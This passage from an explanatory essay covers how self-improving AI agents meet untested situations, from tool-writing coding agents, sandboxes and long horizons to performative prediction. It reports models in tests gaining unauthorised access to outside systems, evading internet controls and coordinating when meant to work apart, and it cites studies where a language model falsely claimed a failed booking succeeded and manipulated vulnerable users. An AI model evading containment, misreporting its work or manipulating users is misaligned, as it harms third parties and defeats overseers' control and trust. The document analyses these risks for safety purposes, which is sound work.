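*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent whose tools are all of this kind. The agent starts with only a command line and writes scripts while it works on a bug. After each step, a short message prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. One script searches the code, skipping irrelevant folders and showing at most 20 matches. The agent could have done the same with a long chain of ordinary commands. Another script edits files and warns the agent if the text to be replaced is missing. The standard command reports success in that case, so the agent may wrongly believe it has made the change.

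These scripts don't let the agent reach any new state, because it could already write and run scripts, but they do make some states much more likely. If a search takes five commands and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes about 33% of its searches. If a script raises the completion rate to 95%, the weight on a completed search is about 2.9, so the incumbent's records still contain plenty of evidence about what happens after a completed search.

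With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 75.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for the same basic harness without tool-writing. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77.4% and 74.2%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the agent solved 45.8%, slightly more than the 43.6% for a harness whose tools engineers built by hand in nearly 7,000 lines of code. A smaller experiment showed a larger rise, from 62% to 76%, but that was a difference of only seven problems out of 50.

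Even a shorthand tool can make an agent worse. On the same 50 problems, the score of GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% because it did not understand the tools' purpose and often got stuck in a loop. An ordinary benchmark was enough to reveal this, since the tools behave the same way in the test as in use. The agent also discards its tools after each task, so a bad tool can't affect the next task. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks. That would let a bad tool persist, but it still would not add any reachable states.

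*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes an agent that permanently edits its own harness, which starts as 49 lines with a single command-line tool. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on held-out tasks, and their edited harnesses roughly matched general-purpose ones built by professional engineers. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. The additions included shortening long outputs, compressing the history and having the work independently reviewed. While editing the harness, the agent could reach only a few websites, such as those that supply software packages. An agent can therefore improve its tools without gaining new permissions.

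### Sandboxes, networks and money

A sandbox is an isolated computer that a developer can wipe and restart. If a coding agent gets a compiler for a new language there, the new states it can reach are all inside the sandbox. The incumbent's records contain no evidence about the compiler, but the developer can easily collect that evidence by running the candidate a thousand times. Some shift is still possible, because users may bring the agent work in the new language, and the agent's code leaves the sandbox when someone merges it.

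Network access lets an agent reach states that involve other people's computers. Read access is a much milder change than write access, because an agent that only downloads pages mainly changes its own information, while one that can post, send messages or place orders changes what other people and programs have to deal with. They may respond in ways the incumbent never prompted, and the developer can't reset them for another trial.

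Money, credentials and the power to start other agents are even harder to test, because a system can use them to gain further affordances. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its present affordances from what it could do with those it could obtain later. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives the example of access to cloud accounts and credentials, which a system could use to allocate resources to itself or widen its own privileges. A developer who tests only the actions available now will miss those that become possible after a purchase or login. An agent that can start 100 others also creates conditions that a test of one agent lacks, such as many agents competing for the same resource.

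Wider access can also make mistakes easier to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra resources can improve verification, monitoring and recovery. A coding agent with permission to read error reports from live software could notice a failure that its tests missed. So a tool with wider access isn't necessarily worse, but it needs more evidence before adoption.

### Agents that left their test environments

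The states an agent can reach depend on its skill as well as its tools, and developers can misjudge both. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the test environments had no internet connection, and the models were told so in their instructions. Most of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

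In a sealed environment, the same behaviour would have affected only fictional companies. The developers were wrong about which affordances the system had, so they thought they were running a sandbox test when the test had network access. The scoring would not have revealed the harm, because it fell on organisations outside the test. When Anthropic contacted two of them, neither had noticed the harm.

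Such events can be too rare for a short trial to catch. Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including one. This assumes that every run was equally risky, which is unlikely, since four of the six used the same fictional scenario. A short trial that included that scenario would have had a much better chance of catching one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which models under test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them narrow access so they could install software packages, but this let them reach far more states than OpenAI had intended. The agents also cooperated when they were supposed to work separately,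 which a test of a single agent would not have revealed. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Both cases are good evidence that a developer should check what a system can actually reach before widening its access, and check again when the model improves. A tool that confines one model to a sandbox may give a more skilled model a route to the internet. Neither case was a ranking reversal, because neither company was choosing between an incumbent and a candidate. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to expand a system's affordances and releasing in stages.

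### What a realistic sandbox can test

Developers can test dangerous affordances in a simulated copy of the world, with inboxes, bank accounts and websites, where the candidate can take the new action thousands of times before it has any real access. These trials can make up for the lack of old records only if the simulated world reacts as the real one would. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a scale for how much consequential action a test scenario offers, from 1 for a purely advisory conversation to 10 for broad and direct powers. A scenario can score 10 and still be a poor test, because the scale doesn't measure how realistically the simulated world reacts.

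The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Let $P$ be the real distribution of responses to the new action and $\hat{P}$ the sandbox's version. If the candidate uses the action once in a share $u$ of its tasks, scores lie between 0 and 1, and everything else in the sandbox is accurate, then

$$|\text{sandbox score} - \text{real score}| \le u \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\hat{P}, P).$$

With $u = 20\%$ and a total variation distance of 30%, the error is at most 6 points, so a tested gain of 8 points would still be a real gain. Knowing that the distance is 30% and not 80% is harder, and requires some data on real responses.

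The developer can put a real compiler, calculator, file editor or test suite in the sandbox, so its responses will be real too. A copy of a database or a saved collection of documents works well until the original changes. A simulated online service can return answers in the right format, but it may not reproduce the real service's outages or limits on heavy use. People are the hardest to simulate, particularly when their behaviour will change after they have dealt with the agent for a while.

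In a hypothetical example, the candidate version of a coding agent can email the maintainers of other software projects, and the incumbent can't. In 20% of tasks, the agent lacks a fact about another project. The incumbent guesses and is right 25% of the time. The candidate asks the maintainers and solves the task only if they reply. In the sandbox, simulated maintainers answer 60% of the emails, a rate the developer measured accurately from a few real ones. The gain in testing is therefore $20\% \times (60\% - 25\%)$, or 7 points. After adoption, the maintainers receive thousands of these emails and start ignoring them, so the reply rate falls to 15%. The candidate is now 2 points worse than the incumbent would be on the same tasks.

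The candidate caused this ranking reversal, so the developer could not have predicted it by measuring the original reply rate more carefully. By trying different reply rates in the sandbox, however, the developer could have found that the candidate loses its advantage below 25%, and then watched the real rate after adoption.

Safety concerns make it harder to run such tests with access to the real world. After the incidents, OpenAI began creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access, while Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against its risks. A test of a compiler loses little from more isolation, but a test of email, payment or publishing tools loses the real responses that the developer most needs to observe.

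## Longer tasks with fewer checks

An agent that acts for longer before anyone checks its work can reach situations that its tests never covered, even without a new tool. The agent's horizon is how long it acts between checks, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A harness edit could lengthen the horizon by removing a rule that makes a coding agent stop for approval every ten steps. Developers could also lengthen it without editing anything, by checking the agent's work once a day instead of once an hour.

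Task length matters because each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. If a coding agent misreads an error message at step 3, it may spend the next 20 steps trying to fix something that already worked. Suppose a candidate has a 1% chance of acting differently from the incumbent at each step. The chance of at least one difference is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. After that, the incumbent's records may not describe the situations the candidate faces, even if the users, tools and outside world have stayed the same.

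### Where the unknown states enter

The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, shows exactly where the missing information is. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960.

Let a task last $T$ steps, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average total score that system $\pi$ earns on it. The state $s$ is everything that affects what happens next, such as the files and the conversation so far. Let $V_t^\pi(s)$ be the average score that the incumbent $\pi$ would earn from step $t$ to the end, starting in state $s$. Let $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the next action is $a$ and the incumbent takes over afterwards. The difference, $A_t^\pi(s,a) = Q_t^\pi(s,a) - V_t^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of $a$ over what the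 incumbent would have done. For a candidate $\pi'$, the lemma is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi'}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi'(\cdot|s)}\big[A_t^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_t^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states in which the candidate finds itself at step $t$. In words, the candidate's total lead is the sum of the advantages of its actions, averaged over the states that the candidate itself reaches.

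To see why, suppose the candidate takes the first $k$ steps and the incumbent finishes the task. With $k=0$ the incumbent does everything, and with $k=T$ the candidate does. Raising $k$ by one changes only who takes one step, so the average score changes by that step's advantage. Adding up all $T$ changes gives the difference between the candidate's average score and the incumbent's.

The incumbent's logs provide samples from $d_t^{\pi}$, but the lemma averages over $d_t^{\pi'}$. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses a version with the two policies swapped, which averages over the incumbent's states instead. But in that version, each action's value depends on how well the candidate would do afterwards, so somebody still has to run the candidate.

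In an invented example, the incumbent does 1 point of useful work per step and never breaks the project. The candidate does 1.1 points per step, but each step has a 1% chance of breaking the project. The candidate never detects the break, and its work after that is worthless. If given a broken project, the incumbent would repair it in one step.

On 10-step tasks, the candidate averages 10.5 points and the incumbent 10. The candidate loses its lead just after step 20, and on 100-step tasks it averages 69.7 points, compared with the incumbent's 100. Running more 10-step tests would make a developer more confident in the candidate, even though it is worse at long tasks.

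In the lemma's terms, each step the candidate takes on an intact project has an advantage of about 0.09, because it gains 0.1 points of work but has a 1% chance of creating the need for a one-step repair. Each step on a broken project has an advantage of about −1, because the incumbent would have repaired the project. Over 100 steps, the advantages add up to a lead of 9 points when averaged over the incumbent's logs, which contain only intact projects, but to a deficit of 30 when averaged over the states the candidate actually reaches.

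*Muesli* (2021), which presents a reinforcement learning algorithm, splits the lemma in a similar way. According to the paper, performance can fall when a state the new policy wasn't trained on becomes more common. The algorithm keeps this risk small by limiting how much each update changes the policy.

A test that ran the candidate for 100 steps would have exposed the problem. Loops such as *Self-Harness* already run each candidate through whole tasks, so they sample the states that the candidate's own actions lead to, but only up to the length of the test tasks. Unlike a change in how people use a system, this kind of shift can therefore be detected before adoption by tests as long as the real work.

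### How bad it can get

The classic worst-case limits come from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert such as a human driver. The simplest method is to record what the expert does and train the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But once the program is driving, its own mistakes can take it to parts of the road where the expert never went.

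*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, then the learner's total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$.

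The square arises because the chance of making a mistake within $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$, and a learner that can't recover from its first mistake can fail at up to $T$ steps. In the worst case, the mistakes come at the beginning. A learner that always gets the first of 100 steps wrong, but would copy the expert perfectly in the states the expert reaches in the other 99, has an average error of 1%. If it can't recover from that first mistake, it may fail at all 100 steps.

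The limit is much lower if $\varepsilon$ measures the error in the states the learner itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With an error rate of 1% and $u=1$, the limits are as follows.

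| Steps | Error measured in the expert's states ($\varepsilon T^2$) | Error measured in the learner's states ($u\varepsilon T$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

Making a task ten times as long raises the first limit a hundredfold and the second tenfold. Both limits are worst cases, and a typical learner does better. Even the candidate that never repaired a broken project would spend an average of 37 of its 100 steps on a broken project. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task even if the expert takes over, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second limit is no better than the first.

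Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to get a low error rate in the learner's own states. The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. The guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, because the only way to sample the learner's states is to run the learner. A self-improving system may also lack an expert who knows the right action in a strange state.

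The same distinction applies to acceptance tests. Checking a candidate's next action at points from the incumbent's logs resembles training on the expert's states, so a 99% agreement rate guarantees very little about how the candidate will perform on a 100-step task.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Long tasks are harder even when a system's error rate never changes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from this simple case. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot correct a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The length at which its success rate falls to $s$ is therefore

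$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

This compounding alone does not reverse rankings. A candidate with 99.5% accuracy per step completes 95% of 10-step tasks, compared with 90% for an incumbent with 99% accuracy. On 100-step tasks, they complete 61% and 37%, so the candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 24. The ranking can reverse on longer tasks only if something else changes along the way, such as the error rate per step.

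Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right.

Even so, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer directly. The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on, so the models were not just carrying old mistakes forward.

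The conversation was getting longer, which can by itself reduce accuracy. To separate this from the effect of the mistakes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models performed almost perfectly after an error-free history but got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the conversation contains its earlier ones. Larger models handled long conversations better but were still prone to self-conditioning.

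This shift is entirely self-induced, since the dictionary, the instructions and the user stay the same and only the model's output changes the situation. A short test would miss it, because the history is still mostly correct after a few turns.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to think (write out their reasoning) before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training for success makes a model less likely to continue patterns it sees. Another is that the system removes old reasoning from the conversation, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while several large models that answered directly could manage no more than six.

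Other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when older turns don't matter. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped one model family at first, but the checks used up the context window and made accuracy fall sooner. Some thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Adding numbers is much simpler than agents' usual work, where there may be several good plans and a mistake may be easy to undo. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though these figures depend on their own judgement of what caused each failure. The addition experiment gives good evidence that the effect exists and that a change in how a model reasons can remove it. It gives little evidence about how common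 the problem is now, because its models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Tests as long as the work

Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR usually measures this by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If unrepaired mistakes still compounded as in the simple formula, the error rate per step would have to fall tenfold each year to produce tenfold growth.

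The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can safely work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. By the simple formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have one of 8.7 hours at 80% and only 23 minutes at 99%. METR does not measure the 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks.

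The exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

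Horizons may be much shorter on everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of task, but it is a reason not to assume that a model can work unsupervised on a company's own projects for as long as its benchmark score suggests.

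Long tasks are expensive to test, partly because of the cost of timing humans on them. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long each one takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. A developer who only wants to compare two versions of an agent can skip this expense, since the comparison doesn't depend on human times.

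The developer still needs enough long tasks. METR's test suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If a model passes half of those 31, the standard error of its pass rate is 9 percentage points. Repeating a task helps less when the model tends to get the same result each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If long tasks followed that pattern, running each one six times would reduce the standard error only to between 7 and 8 points.

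In early 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6's horizon precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later added longer tasks.

A developer also cannot replace one long task with many short ones. A thousand 10-step tests contain as many steps as a hundred 100-step tests, but none of the shorter tests reaches step 50. METR similarly does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

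Running the tests also takes time. METR does six runs of each task, which should take about a day in total but usually takes one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to look for runs in which the agent cheated. A loop that proposes an edit every day could not test each one this way.

Scoring can be the hardest part when no program can check the answer. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. People had to read and score the work, which would be slow in a loop with hundreds of candidates.

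### When errors don't build up

The worst-case limits assume that a system never gets back on track, but coding agents often do. They run the tests, see an error and fix it. Suppose the candidate that sometimes breaks the project now has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. Over a long task, the share of steps it spends on a broken project rises towards

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.20} \approx 4.8\%,$$

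and goes no higher. The cost of its mistakes then grows in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. This is enough to restore its lead at every length, and even a 10% chance of repair would do.

A developer could instead have someone check the project and repair any damage after every 10 steps. The average scores would be as follows.

| Version | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
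| Incumbent | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Candidate, no repair | 10.5 | 69.7 |
| Candidate, 20% chance of repair per step | 10.7 | 105.0 |
| Candidate, outside check every 10 steps | 10.5 | 105.2 |

So a ranking reversal on long tasks depends heavily on whether the candidate notices its own mistakes. A developer can test this fairly easily by giving the candidate a project that is already broken, much as Sinha and colleagues gave models histories full of errors. But the test covers only the kinds of damage the developer thinks of. Some mistakes also can't be repaired, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

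Later theory also weakens the case for quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that a learner can sometimes avoid it using only recordings of the expert, by choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable.

A simplified version of the argument counts mistakes per run instead of per step. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner must choose among 1,000 possible policies, one of which is the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert at least once in a fraction $x$ of runs has a chance of at most $(1-x)^n$ of matching $n$ recorded runs perfectly. With 1,000 recordings, the chance that any policy with $x$ above 1.15% matches them all is at most about 1%. A learner that picks a policy matching every recording will almost certainly follow the expert through at least 98.85% of runs,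 however long they are. Even if each departure ruins the entire run, the average loss is at most 1.15 steps in a 100-step run and 11.5 in a 1,000-step run, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the run.

The older result still holds because it takes the error rate per step as given, and a 1% error rate at each step may mean that most long runs contain a mistake. The newer result shows that full-length recordings can rule out a learner that makes errors this often. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the expert after adjusting the scores for length.

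The guarantee requires that the set of possible policies include the expert's and that the learner use the same parameters at every step. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can return. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random, as language models usually do, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that Ross and colleagues required. Every recording must also be as long as the task, so the theory reduces the number of long runs a developer needs but not their length.

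Frequent checks avoid the need for long runs altogether, because they turn one long task back into several short ones. If a check every $k$ steps finds and repairs all damage, the worst-case loss is $\varepsilon k^2$ for each stretch. A task of $T$ steps has $T/k$ stretches, so the total is

$$\frac{T}{k}\cdot \varepsilon k^2 = \varepsilon k T.$$

If a task has 100 steps and a 1% error rate, checking every 10 steps lowers the limit from 100 to 10. The acceptance test then needs to cover only 10 steps at a time, if each stretch starts in the kinds of states the test sampled.

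Checks also take work. In the invented case, the candidate leads by about half a point over each 10-step stretch, so a check that takes more than half a step's work would cancel the gain. An automatic test suite may take less than that, but it finds only the faults somebody wrote a test for. A person may notice more, but people usually let an agent work longer because they want to spend less time checking it.

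## Modifications that change the world, the data or the test

Some changes that an AI system makes outlast its current task and affect later versions of the system. It can change how people and markets behave, produce data that later versions learn from, and write or judge the code and tests that developers use to measure those versions. By contrast, a coding agent that misreads an error message may spoil the rest of its task, but the next task can start afresh.

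### Predictions that people react to

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default. The higher rate then makes them more likely to default.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers set in training. The distribution map $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, as $D(\pi)$ did earlier for a system $\pi$. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on an example $z$. A model can then be performatively stable or performatively optimal:

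$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

These are the stable model and the best overall model described earlier. Retraining a stable model on the data it brings about returns the same model.

A stable prediction may not have the lowest error, as a simplified version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the published prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a prediction of 83.3% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, even though the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The exaggerated prediction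 makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

### When retraining settles down

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model under conditions that involve three numbers:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
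- The number $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model.
- The number $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the parameters or the data change.

Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from retraining on $D(\theta)$. For any two starting models,

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

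If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between the two models by at least a fixed factor, so they converge to the same model. Sengupta later used a sensitivity $\varepsilon$ in an acceptance test.

In the simplest case, a model predicts a single number, such as how many minutes people will spend watching a video. The website promotes videos with high predictions, so the true mean is $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared error, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$ and the best retrained prediction is the current mean:

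$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| $\varepsilon = 1.2$ | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each round of retraining halves the prediction's distance from 20. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the prediction grows without limit. A stable value still exists at −50, but each round moves the prediction 20% further from it.

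Every update in the lower row would pass an acceptance test. When the prediction is 10, the true mean is 22, so a candidate that predicts 22 clearly does better on the available data. Once that candidate is in use, the mean rises to 36.4 and the error grows from 12 to 14.4. The new prediction is still better than the old one, which would now be wrong by 26.4, but the update has increased the error of both.

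### Why large language agents may not meet the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. For example, if the error is linear instead of curving upwards, the best model can jump from one end of its range to the other every round, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

A large language model does not meet the curvature assumption, since its error is not a bowl-shaped function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. According to *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025), this approach can guarantee convergence for a neural network, because the error can be bowl-shaped in the predictions. But the result covers models that predict labels, not agents that take long series of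 actions. Most self-improvement loops also keep a candidate that did better than the incumbent, rather than finding the best model for the current data.

The limit on sensitivity fails whenever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps when the predicted chance falls below the level at which the school offers help. Similarly, a company might stop reviewing an agent's code once its success rate passes 90%. A small improvement, from 89.9% to 90.1%, would then cause a large change in the agent's situation.

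Retraining can cycle in such cases. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it learns from all outcomes so far, it predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, and gradually settles near one half.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this for learning methods whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among the successive models such a method produces, the mixture is approximately stable, however the models change the data. The guarantees cover errors that are convex (loosely, bowl-shaped, possibly with straight sides), which still excludes the weights of large language models. A stable mixture may also perform badly, since stability is judged only against other models on the data the mixture produced.

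*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the threshold $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 1$, finding a single stable model becomes as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model.

Their result covers the worst case, in which many parameters interact. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that simpler feedback is manageable even when it is strong. In the video example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the first two updates raise the prediction by 10 and then 12. Dividing 12 by 10 gives $\varepsilon$, and from that anyone can calculate the stable value of −50 without more retraining.

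Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make the loop converge. If the penalty divides each retrained prediction by 1.5, the prediction approaches 33.3 even with $\varepsilon = 1.2$. The true mean is then 50, so the prediction is stable but much too low. Hardt responds that the items keep their ranking even if the predicted values are wrong, and that the ranking is often enough for choosing between them.

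This requires the feedback to be equally strong for every item. Suppose one video would get 10 minutes without promotion and has $\varepsilon = 0.2$, while another would get 8 minutes and has $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With no penalty, the predictions for the two videos settle at 12.5 and 16 minutes, so the worse video ranks first.

### Learners that exploit the shift they cause

The coin example showed that a model can reduce its measured error by changing the world. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms would do this even when their designers wanted them to consider only the current step.

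In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best predictions are both zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier. Ordinary training, which responds only to the current error, did not teach it to do this.

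The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The error measure stayed the same, but the learners often began to predict values above 0.5. A learner that had made its own problem easier scored better at the next comparison, so the procedure was more likely to copy it.

In a second test, a learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, but population-based training often produced learners that did. Without any selection between learners, one standard algorithm still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it often cooperated in rounds where the reward was already higher because it had cooperated in the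 round before.

The third experiment simulated a news site whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them and visited less if they disliked it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also changed the users' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the users' changing interests.

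Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any change a learner made went to the learner that replaced it. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site.

The programs were tiny and ran in environments deliberately designed to include the shift. For self-improvement, the most important result is that an outer loop can reward behaviour that the inner training does not reward. A loop that keeps the best-scoring version of an agent is one example. If it tests each candidate in a fresh environment, as *Self-Harness* does, a candidate gains nothing from earlier changes it made to the world, but if it scores candidates after weeks of real use, a candidate can raise its score by making its users easier to please.

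*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports related behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model trained repeatedly on approval from simulated users. In one setting the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, where only 2% of users were easily influenced, it learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

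Lying about a booking is score gaming and doesn't require a shift in the situations the model faces. In a third setting, which is closer to the Krueger experiments, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

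Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. These results come from simulated users and a small 2024 model, so they show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does so in products.

### Training on a model's own outputs

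A model also affects later models when its outputs end up in their training data. The main worry is model collapse, in which each generation learns from the previous one's outputs and quality steadily falls.

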